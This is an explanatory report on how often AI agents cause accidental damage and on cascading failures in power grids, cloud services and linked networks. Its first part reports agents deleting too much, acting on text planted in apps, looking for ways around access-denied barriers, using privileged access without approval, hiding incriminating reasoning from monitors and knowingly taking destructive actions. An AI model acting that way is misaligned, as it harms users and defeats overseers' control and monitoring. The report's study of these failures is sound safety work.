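Most of these harms were of medium severity or lower. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, about one starting point in ten led to harm that the evaluating model rated high or critical. Human reviewers confirmed roughly 80 per cent of the harms they checked, so the reported rates are somewhat too high. Vague requests to clean up repeatedly led agents to delete too much.

An agent can also go wrong before it changes anything, by guessing a detail it should have asked about. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads", using "the card we used last time". Nobody has said who the product leads are, and the account has several saved cards. To pass, the agent must notice these gaps before it books.

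*LPS-Bench* has 570 cases with simulated tools and either harmless or malicious requests. A language model judges every step of each run, not only the outcome. On the harmless requests, 13 models from 2024 and 2025 acted safely in 28.7 per cent of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with 58.6 per cent. When the danger came from a missing detail, as with the tickets, the average fell to 7.4 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5.1, acted safely in 26.5 per cent of cases.

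These scores are not damage rates either, because an agent that guesses the right card fails the test although nobody loses anything, and the test penalises wasteful planning in one of the four kinds of harmless request. The low scores do show that these models seldom stopped to check. When Chen, Hu and colleagues told them to pause for confirmation if a request was ambiguous, the gains were limited and inconsistent. Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but it couldn't say whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

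### From test rates to ordinary rates

*VeriHarm-Bench* tests agents only on tasks that had already led another agent to cause damage, so its damage rate is not an estimate of how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. Chen, Wei and colleagues started with 200 ordinary programming tasks. They had two language models reword each task, with up to five attempts, until a weaker agent both completed the job and caused damage. The first attempt achieved this in 16 per cent of cases with one model and 21 per cent with the other. The researchers discarded every task on which the search failed, then picked the 150 best of the 1,046 successes. The four models in the final test took no part in the search.

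The desktop study shows the effect of wording even more clearly. For Operator and Haiku, it counts only tasks that caused no harm in five runs by each agent with the original wording. The measured harm rate for these tasks therefore rises from zero to a very high level after a search for a worse wording. Other agents also ran 117 of the successful rewordings without further adaptation, and between 35 and 54 per cent caused harm in at least one of three runs.

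To estimate the rate in ordinary use, we would need to know how often real requests contain such a trap. None of these tests measures that share, and it probably differs between users, because an experienced administrator is more likely to name the files that an agent must leave alone. If one request in 200 contained a trap, and an agent caused damage in 58 per cent of those, about 0.3 per cent of all requests would lead to damage. If one request in ten contained a trap, the figure would be nearly 6 per cent.

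The test conditions also remove some ordinary protections. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, no user is present to answer the agent's questions, and if the agent stops before submitting its work, it gets an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. A real user might have explained that the second file had to be kept.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) gives a better comparison because it includes the ordinary version of each task. It tested 16 models on up to 618 tasks in nine simulated apps. With nothing added to the apps, agents caused an irreversible effect outside the task in 1.5 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 25.2 per cent when the user's request stayed the same but text the agent read during the task called for a change in an app the task didn't need.

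Another change made the agent's action return an error that didn't show whether the action had taken effect. Agents mishandled this in about half of the runs, typically by trying again without checking. In 41 per cent of those runs the action took effect twice, which for a payment would mean paying twice. An inexperienced user can't prevent this by wording the request more carefully, because the danger comes from a message in the inbox or a fault in somebody else's service.

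The 1.5 per cent is probably the closest of these figures to an ordinary rate for a whole task, but it comes from a simulation and averages over weak and strong models. A developer's own tests can also miss the worst behaviour, which makes agents look safer than they are. After several cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic found that the model was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task, and that this willingness was more serious than anything in its earlier system cards (the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models). Claude had also tended to dismiss evidence that it was working on the real internet. The work in these incidents was very different from office chores.

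### Do newer models do better?

Newer models do much better in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with earlier models on tasks in email, sales and project management software. OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but every task had a safe way to finish. It ran them with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, a set of instructions telling the agent when to ask for the user's approval. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes.

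| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of those below | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
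| Disrupted service | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Restriction bypassed | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Sol rarely took destructive actions, and either the newer model or the policy alone eliminated them in these tests. Unauthorised transactions remained more common, and a mistaken purchase may be just as hard to undo as a deletion. The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's, perhaps because Astra already avoided most of the mistakes the policy addresses.

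Another OpenAI test, which resembles the start of the PocketOS accident, measures whether a model respects a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent, although most of these situations had low stakes. OpenAI warns that a model with no failures in a particular test may still violate some restrictions elsewhere.

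OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff, which is closer to ordinary work than a test built around traps. Astra was flagged about 53 per cent less often than Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave an automated job broader permissions than it needed. However, the flags came from a review of each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better.

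Anthropic's models have not improved with every release. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that the model initiates risky behaviour less than Sonnet 4.6 did, although it is less aligned overall than the larger Opus and Mythos models. Claude Mythos 5, however, did slightly worse in behavioural tests than the earlier Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and analysis of its internal workings indicates that it recognises these actions as transgressions while it takes them. Better knowledge of what counts as damage would not be enough to prevent such accidents.

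The independent tests also give mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Opus 5 completed the task but caused damage in 56 per cent of tasks, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.8. More capable models were generally safer in *LPS-Bench* too. But in Lia and Dipta's simulation, adding a stray request to change another app lowered the strong models' scores the most. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6 per cent of the ordinary tasks but only 53.2 per cent with the request added. Qwen3.5 35B, one of the weakest models, fell only from 39.8 to 38.9 per cent. Strong agents came across more of the planted hazards, and they are presumably also better at carrying out the unwanted change.

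### Better agents with more access

A lower accident rate may not reduce total harm if people respond by giving the agent more tasks or access to more valuable systems. Total harm is the number of tasks times the chance of an accident per task times the average loss per accident. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, and the agent causes an accident in one task in 1,000, at an average cost of $500. The expected loss is $500 a year. The firm then switches to a better model that causes an accident in only one task in 10,000. Because the model is more reliable, the firm gives it 10,000 tasks a year and connects it to the live customer database, where an average accident costs $50,000. The firm can still expect one accident a year, but its expected loss rises to $50,000.

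Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own models by comparing them with mountain guides, a comparison reproduced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because the experienced guide can take them up harder climbs. Anthropic's risk report describes Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model up to then, meaning the one that behaved most as its developers intended. But *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* includes a warning that a more capable model can do greater harm when it acts on a dangerous misunderstanding of a user's request.

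Some evidence suggests that people give better agents more freedom. In *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic says it used the model broadly because the model was reliable, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. More experienced Claude Code users also use automatic approval more often, although this trend relates to the user's experience rather than the model's quality. A later Anthropic study reports that use is growing too, with the share of GitHub projects that show signs of coding agents more than doubling since late 2025. It also found that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week using the tool.

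An agent that makes fewer mistakes should do less damage if the firm doesn't give it more access or more work. Even with more work, total harm could fall if the agent replaces a person who made more errors, but none of these tests compares agents with people on the same tasks. The average loss is harder to estimate than the chance of a mistake because it depends on who else relies on the damaged system.

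## How does one failure overload the next?

A failure can spread inside a single network when the surviving parts have to take over the failed part's work. Engineers have studied this most closely in power grids and large computer services. None of the agent accidents described so far clearly spread this way, but the research helps explain why a small fault usually has little effect but occasionally shuts down a whole network.

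### Losing one line out of three

Suppose three identical power lines run side by side from a power station to a city. Each can carry 100 units of power and is carrying 70. If one line trips (switches itself off), the city still draws 210 units, so the other two lines must carry 105 each. Both are overloaded and fail, and the city loses power. If each line had been carrying 60 units, the remaining two would have carried 90 each, which is within their capacity.

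Both cases begin with the same fault and differ only by ten units of load per line. Until a line fails, the lights stay on in both cases, so the city's residents wouldn't notice the difference.

Grid engineers guard against cascading overloads with the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid of N elements to keep working after the loss of any one of them. With three equal parallel lines, each can carry at most two-thirds of its capacity, because the remaining two must share the load if one fails. With ten lines, the limit is nine-tenths. The criterion covers only one loss at a time. If three lines carry 60 units each, a second failure would leave the last line carrying 180, so operators need to restore the first line or reduce demand before another failure.

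In a larger network, the lost load doesn't divide so evenly. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, by Motter and Lai, gives a simple model of this. Every pair of nodes (such as power stations or internet routers) exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. A node's capacity is (1 + α) times its starting load, so α is its safety margin. When one node fails, its paths move to other nodes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded. In this model, the lines carrying 70 units had an α of 0.43, but they needed at least 0.5 because losing one line raises the load on the others by half.

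Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. When each node could carry 20 per cent more than its normal load, removing the most heavily loaded node shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Removing a node at random did little on average, because most nodes carry little load. When every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even with only 5 per cent spare capacity. In a map of the western US power grid, losing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its original size, even when every node had twice the capacity it normally needed.

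Results for random failures may understate the danger from accidents, which are more like random failures than planned attacks but don't strike entirely at random. People make changes to the systems they use, and an agent with an administrator's login can reach the busiest database as easily as the least used one. Motter and Lai make a similar point about natural disasters, since communication and financial centres are concentrated in earthquake zones around the Pacific.

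### Where the electricity goes

Electricity divides among all the available routes according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, rather than following the shortest path. A model that uses only the map of connections (a topological model) can therefore wrongly predict where the power goes. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) gives an example. In many topological models, when a node fails, its load passes to the two nodes next to it. In an electrical network with the same layout, the power flows through two other nodes instead, and one of the failed node's neighbours ends up carrying nothing.

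Hines and colleagues simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and in a standard test network. They calculated a topological measure, the number of generators each node could still reach along working lines. They also calculated the size of the blackout, using a model in which power reroutes according to physical laws, overloaded lines switch off and customers are cut off when supply falls short.

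Loss of connections and blackout size showed similar trends on average but agreed poorly in individual simulations. Their correlation was 0.48 overall and only 0.21 for random failures, where loss of connections explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in blackout size. Many disturbances that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts. Someone with a complete map of the connections could therefore still badly misjudge the damage.

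The amount of power passing through a node was a better guide to the damage its loss would cause. Losing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten least busy. An earlier topological study, which had attracted attention from government and the press, concluded that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage. Hines and colleagues found no support for this, although they measured load differently.

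### Counting failures by generation

Another approach ignores the routes and counts failures. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, treat a cascade like a family tree, in which each failure has some number of "children". If each failure causes r others on average, one trigger causes r failures in the next generation, r² in the one after, and so on. When r is below 1, the average total, including the trigger, is

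1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

This gives an average of 2 failures at r = 0.5, 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. At r = 1 the average has no limit. When r is above 1, a cascade may die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until something outside the model stops it, such as operators cutting off customers or the grid splitting into separate parts.

The value of r depends on how heavily the network is loaded. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) sets out the model behind this approximation, in which each failure adds the same small load to every surviving line. Suppose the lines' spare capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 10 units, and the extra load from one failure breaks 0.45 lines on average. If demand rises until the spare capacities lie between 0 and 5 units, twice as many lines are close to their limit, and the same extra load breaks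 0.9 lines on average. This doubling of r makes the average cascade more than five times as large, increasing it from about 1.8 failures to 10.

Real grids usually stay well below this level. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) calculates an r of 0.28 from a utility's outage records, or about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. Cascading still made the larger events much more common. Only 0.2 per cent of events began with more than five lines out, but 2.7 per cent ended that way. Dobson and Carreras point out that most short cascades cause no blackout, because engineers design and operate the grid to cope with them.

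### Heavy tails and misleading averages

Cascades vary widely around the average total. If the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent rare events, then at r = 0.9 about 41 per cent of triggers cause no further failure. The average is still ten because a few triggers cause very long cascades.

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning extremely large blackouts are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examined records of 646 North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. For large blackouts, the chance of exceeding a given size was roughly inversely proportional to that size, so blackouts above 10,000 megawatts would be about a tenth as common as those above 1,000. If cost is proportional to the power lost, each tenfold range of sizes adds about the same amount to the total cost.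 The paper puts the total risk from large blackouts well above that from small ones, which would follow if costs rise faster than size.

In the tail, the chance of exceeding size x falls as x to the power −α. (This α is unrelated to Motter and Lai's safety margin.) A smaller α means a heavier tail, and the theoretical average is infinite when α is 1 or less. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports an α of 1.3 for the number of outages in large events at one utility, and cites 0.83 for the minutes its customers spent without power. A utility has a limited number of customers, so its true average must be finite. But an average over a few years depends mostly on whether those years included a very large event. The paper therefore averages the logarithm of the number of outages, which gives the largest events less weight.

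Estimates of harm from agents depend on the average loss per accident, so they could have the same problem. Suppose 99 accidents cost $1,000 each and the hundredth costs $10 million. The average is $1,000 before the last accident and about $101,000 after it. Existing accident reports aren't enough to tell whether losses from agents have a heavy tail. If they do, a firm that has had 99 cheap accidents knows little about its average loss.

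Researchers disagree about why blackouts have a heavy tail. The branching process produces a heavy tail without any other cause when r is near 1. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) describes a conjecture that grids move towards this critical point as growing demand uses up spare capacity and engineers restore some of it by upgrading the lines that fail. The measured r of 0.28 fits poorly with a grid that is always near 1, though a long-run average could be this low even if r came close to 1 on a few days.

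*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a rival explanation based on city sizes. In US data, the heavy tail of city populations closely matches that of the number of customers affected by blackouts. On this account, a blackout can be huge because it cuts off a huge city, even if the grid is far from a critical point.

Some models don't produce the heavy tail. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) found that Motter and Lai's model mostly produces either small or near-total blackouts, except in small, sparsely connected networks. Valdez and colleagues attribute such differences between models to the order of failures. Some simulations remove all the overloaded parts at once, while others remove one at a time, recalculating the flows after each, which can relieve some of the remaining overloads.

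### Overload that outlasts its cause

A computer service can remain overloaded even after someone fixes the original fault. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. The most familiar kind is a retry storm, in which programs keep the service overloaded by resending requests that got no response.

Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 60. Any program that gets no answer within a second resends its request, sending it at most three times in total. A faulty cable then slows the server for half a minute. Requests time out, the programs resend them, and soon 180 requests arrive every second. The queue grows so long that programs stop waiting before the server reaches their requests, and the server works at full speed on answers that go unused.

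An engineer replaces the cable, but the 180 requests a second keep coming because the programs still aren't getting answers in time. The server can recover by itself only if new requests fall to about 33 a second, since three times 33 is just under 100. Bronson and colleagues call the server stable below that level. Between 33 and 100 it is vulnerable, which means it works normally until something disturbs it. A 60 per cent load, which was safe for the three power lines, is nearly twice the safe level here.

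Companies run their services in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache of recent answers handles nine in ten requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business in a decade. About 45 per cent of the triggers were undetected bugs or engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by turning requests away. Outages most often lasted four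 to ten hours.

These percentages are rough, because companies mainly publish reports on serious outages and some reports gave too little detail to confirm that the failure was metastable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. It adds that, in the worst case, a retry storm spreads from one service to others.

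Being able to undo an action is therefore less protection than it seems. If an agent changes a network setting and restores it a minute later, the retries that the change set off may still keep the service down for hours.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025 more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the cascade to rising voltage rather than overloaded power lines, and describes it as the first European blackout with that cause.

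The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Long, lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage, while generators can absorb it and lower the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less, and the voltage rose. The high voltage then made other plants disconnect to protect their equipment, so even less reactive power was absorbed and the voltage rose again.

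The table follows ENTSO-E and a longer account of the investigators' 472-page report, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators calm it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to climb, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
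| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Lighter loading would have saved the three lines in the first example, but here it raised the voltage. The automatic defences, which cut off customers when generation falls short, worked as designed but couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, notes that cutting off customers can make high voltage worse. The power-flow model that Hines and colleagues used would have missed this cascade,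 because its simplified equations leave out changes in voltage.

The key safety margin, between the highest voltage Spain allowed and the voltage at which plants could disconnect, was tiny or absent. Spanish rules let the main grid reach 435 kilovolts but required some generators to stay connected only up to that level. Some plants disconnected before the rules allowed. Devices called shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand, and only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. EPRI adds that the number of voltage-controlling power stations scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025.

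The investigators' simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects some commentators' claims that too little inertia or too much renewable energy was to blame. Wind and solar plants can control voltage, but Spanish rules didn't require it, and the grid operator was waiting for approval to change those rules.

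ENTSO-E identifies no single root cause of the blackout. The Granada transformer disconnected only 355 megawatts, when Spain was exporting about 5,000, and the voltage was already rising. The operators' earlier actions had contributed to the rise, although they were following an agreed procedure that did stop the swings.

### The trigger or the state of the network

Researchers can use simulations to test the same trigger under different conditions, which they can't do with a real blackout. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, modelled the grid of the United States and southern Canada, with more than 100,000 lines, using 46 snapshots of different years, seasons and levels of demand. In each run they removed three lines, recalculated the flows and let overheated lines fail one at a time until the cascade stopped. The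 average cascade size varied between snapshots by a factor of between ten and a hundred. A disturbance that had no effect under some conditions could cause a large cascade under others.

In any one snapshot of the grid, less than 1 per cent of lines were vulnerable to overload during a cascade. In Texas, the average was 48 lines out of 7,637. Blackouts of 300 megawatts or more tended to start from failures that were close to one another and to these lines. The location of the trigger therefore matters too, but how dangerous a location is depends on which lines are near their limits at the time. Yang and colleagues checked the sizes of their simulated cascades against real outage records, but their model also simplifies the physics and would not capture a voltage cascade like the Iberian one.

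Under the branching formula, a few bad days can account for most failures. Suppose r is 0.2 on nine days out of ten and 0.95 on the tenth, with the same number of triggers every day. Nearly two-thirds of all failures then happen on the bad days. An engineer who knew only the average r, 0.275, would expect about 1.4 failures per trigger, less than half the true average of 3.1.

A trigger's size can still decide the outcome. Huang and colleagues found in experiments with computer services that whether a vulnerable system tips into lasting failure depends on how vulnerable it is and on the disturbance's size and duration. A brief slowdown may pass unnoticed where a longer one would start a retry storm. But for the small faults that an ordinary mistake is likely to cause, the state of the network generally matters more. If a user's agent has restarted the same server safely fifty times, that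 mostly shows that the network was in a good state each time.

Preventing one trigger also leaves the system vulnerable to others. Yang and colleagues found that the same few lines tend to fail repeatedly and suggest upgrading those first. However, the extra capacity may shift the overload to previously safe lines.

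## Does linking systems make large failures more likely?

Linking two systems can make large failures more or less likely, depending on what the link does. If parts of each system stop working whenever the parts they depend on in the other system stop, a failure can pass back and forth and grow. But a link can also bring spare capacity or better control, which helps contain a failure. The best-known mathematical model covers only the harmful kind of link, and its main real-life example, the Italian blackout of 2003, fits it poorly. The Texas blackout of 2021 is a better example of two systems making each other's failures worse.

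### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks of equal size, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each node is paired with a node in the other network, and if one fails, so does its partner. To keep working, a node must also belong to its network's giant component, a connected group containing a sizeable share of all the nodes. The model treats smaller groups as failed, as if a few power stations cut off from the main grid could not supply anyone.

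Suppose a fault destroys some power stations at random. The communication nodes paired with them lose power and stop. The damage also cuts off other stations from the main grid, so these stop too, along with their paired nodes. The communication network's links follow a different pattern from the grid's, so losing these nodes breaks it up differently and cuts off more of its nodes. The stations paired with those nodes then stop, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail. After the initial fault, nodes fail because they have lost something they need, not because they are overloaded.

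In an earlier version of the paper, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) give a formula for each round. The table shows the percentage of nodes still working when the formula is applied to two random networks with an average of four links per node. The grid breaks up in odd rounds and the communication network in even ones.

| Round | If the fault destroys 30 per cent | If the fault destroys 40 per cent |
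| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 65 | 53 |
| 2 | 59 | 43 |
| 3 | 57 | 39 |
| 5 | 56 | 34 |
| 10 | 56 | 27 |
| 13 | 56 | 18 |
| 14 | 56 | 11 |
| 15 | 56 | 0 |

With 30 per cent destroyed, the damage soon stops spreading. With 40 per cent destroyed, the spread slows to about 1.5 percentage points a round by the eighth round, and an observer might think the worst was over, but it then speeds up until nothing survives. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review with the same title as the original paper, show the same long plateau and sudden drop in simulations of networks with 128,000 nodes.

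### Why the collapse is sudden

Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, reach the final result without following the rounds. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the first damage, and P the share of all nodes still working at the end. A working node must have survived the first damage, which has probability p. It must also have at least one link to a working node in its own network, and its partner must have one in the other network. In a random network with an average of k links per node, a node has kP links to working nodes on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−kP). Multiplying the three probabilities gives

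P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

For a single network, the equation is the same without the square. When P is small, 1 − e^(−kP) is close to kP, so the right-hand side is about pkP. A very small connected cluster can therefore persist when pk is just above 1. As the damage increases, the giant component shrinks smoothly and disappears at p = 1/k.

For the linked pair, the right-hand side is about pk²P², which is far smaller than P when P is small. A small cluster therefore can't sustain itself, so the pair has either a large working cluster or none. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the large cluster disappears when p falls below 2.4554/k, and that it contains a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes just before it disappears.

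With k = 4, a single network keeps its giant component until p falls below 0.25, when three-quarters of its nodes have been lost. The linked pair collapses when p falls below about 0.61, and the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31 per cent to zero. According to the equation, raising the initial loss from 38 to 39 per cent reduces the share still working from 37 per cent to zero. A single network that lost 39 per cent of its nodes would still have about 54 per cent of them connected.

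Losing 39 per cent of the nodes is a very large first fault. Buldyrev and colleagues write that a very small fraction can be enough, which is true only in sparser networks. With an average of 2.5 links per node, the pair collapses after losing about 2 per cent of its nodes, while a single network could lose up to 60 per cent without collapsing.

### Why hubs stop helping

Many networks have a broad degree distribution, meaning that a few nodes (hubs) have very many links and most have only a few. A single network of this kind withstands random failures well. If a fault destroys 40 per cent of nodes at random, a surviving hub with 100 links will almost certainly still have working neighbours, and it keeps many of the other surviving nodes connected.

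In the linked pair, the hub's partner might have only one link. There is a 40 per cent chance that the fault destroys the node at the other end of that link, which cuts off the partner and stops the hub, even though the hub has 100 links in its own network. A broad distribution of links with the same average also has more nodes with very few links, which are easy to cut off. In simulations with 50,000 nodes per network and an average of four links per node, Buldyrev and colleagues found that pairs with broader distributions could withstand less damage.

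This reversal depends on pairing the nodes at random. Engineers would probably give a major substation better communications than a minor one, and other research has found that linked networks generally withstand random failures when hubs in one network depend on hubs in the other.

### Real networks and backup power

Real power grids have too few links to fit the random model. According to *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), a review of this kind of model, two random networks need an average of about 2.46 links per node to have a shared working cluster, even before any damage. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) reports 361 lines between 310 nodes in Italy's high-voltage grid, an average of 2.3 links per node. Two random networks that sparse could not work together, but Italy's grid works because engineers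 planned its lines and because communication equipment tends to follow the same geography. Son and colleagues warn that when networks resemble each other or follow geography, collapse is generally not sudden, and linking can even make it more gradual than in a single network.

The model also assumes that every node depends on a partner, but a communication node with its own generator can run without one, at least for a while. Son and colleagues find that the sudden drop disappears if no more than a third of the nodes in each network depend on the other. Havlin and colleagues report simulations in which nodes had 2.5 links on average. When 70 per cent of nodes in one network and 60 per cent in the other were dependent, the pair was near its breaking point after losing about 25 per cent of its nodes, compared with 2 per cent under full dependence. When the dependent shares were 20 and 75 per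 cent, the pair could lose about 40 per cent of its nodes and broke up gradually.

Backup power therefore helps even if only some sites have it. However, the model does not represent time, so it cannot show that a site with an eight-hour battery is independent of the grid for only eight hours. It also omits logical links, such as those that arise when people change their demand, which *Human Initiated Cascading Failures in Societal Infrastructures* describes.

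### The Italian blackout of 2003

Nearly all of Italy lost power on 28 September 2003. Buldyrev and colleagues present this as a real example of their cascade, in which the shutdown of power stations disabled internet nodes, whose failure shut down more power stations. Later papers repeat the account. For example, *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013) describes a small grid failure that cascaded between the two networks and led to a massive blackout.

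The official investigation by UCTE, the association of European grid operators, found a different sequence. According to its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), a heavily loaded Swiss power line discharged into a tree at 03:01 and tripped. A neighbouring line then carried about 110 per cent of its rated current, which it could safely do for only 15 minutes. At 03:11 the Swiss coordination centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to cut its imports by 300 megawatts. Italy did so within ten minutes, but the cut was too small. At 03:25 the second line, sagging from the heat, also discharged into a tree.

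Twelve seconds later, the remaining lines had tripped and Italy's grid was isolated, short of about 6,600 megawatts, or nearly a quarter of demand. Automatic systems disconnected customers, but power plants were also shutting down, and the grid collapsed after two and a half minutes. UCTE attributes the plant shutdowns to electrical and mechanical causes, such as low frequency and turbine trips, and doesn't list a loss of communications among them.

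Communications failed only during the repairs. At 06:31, three hours after the collapse, the control room in Rome could no longer monitor the grid around Florence and northern Rome, and at 08:50 it also lost Naples and Palermo. UCTE says that the first loss had little effect on how long it took to restore power, but that the second made coordination harder. The last customers got their power back after more than 18 hours.

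Buldyrev and colleagues cite Rosato and colleagues for their account of the Italian blackout. But Rosato and colleagues say that communication failures hampered the restoration of power, not that they spread the blackout. Rosato and colleagues also simulated effects in only one direction, from the power grid to the internet backbone used by Italian research institutions. Buldyrev and colleagues used data from the two networks, connected each internet server to the nearest power station and assumed that each needed the other. The Italian blackout is good evidence that a power failure can disable communications and so delay repairs, but it is not good evidence that a two-way cascade caused the blackout.

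An earlier phone call asking Italy for a larger cut in power imports might have prevented the blackout. AEEG's *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004), a joint investigation by the Italian and French energy regulators, says that Swiss operators lost nine minutes trying to reconnect the first line, then asked for too small a cut. UCTE found that the grid had met the N-1 criterion beforehand because Italy could have switched off its pumping stations to relieve the lines. The regulators reply that this counts only if Italy had agreed to do so, and they found no evidence of an agreement. The two countries' operators therefore depended on each other for information, but the equipment carrying it was working.

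### Links that share the load

Grid operators link their networks so that one can help another. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied these links with a sandpile model. In the model, grains of sand, representing load, fall at random on two networks. A node can hold only so many grains, and when it is full it passes one to each neighbour, which may fill up and do the same. Unlike in Buldyrev's model, a node doesn't need a partner to work.

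Each simulated network had 2,000 nodes, each with three internal links. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.1 to 7.5 per cent, the chance of a cascade reaching more than half of a given network fell by about 70 per cent, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Beyond 7.5 per cent the chance rose again, because more cascades arrived from the other network and because each new link raised the capacity of the nodes it joined, so the networks held more load on average.

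An intermediate number of links best limits the largest cascades within one network, but not other cascades. Small cascades became more common with every added link, and the largest cascades across both networks combined grew. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with external ones, keeping total capacity the same, the largest combined cascades barely grew. The growth therefore came more from the extra load than from the connection itself.

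The best amount of linking also differs between connected networks with unequal capacities. When nodes had three internal links in one network and four in the other, the smaller-capacity network did best with about 5 per cent of nodes linked and the larger with about 30 per cent. The two owners would therefore disagree about how many links to build.

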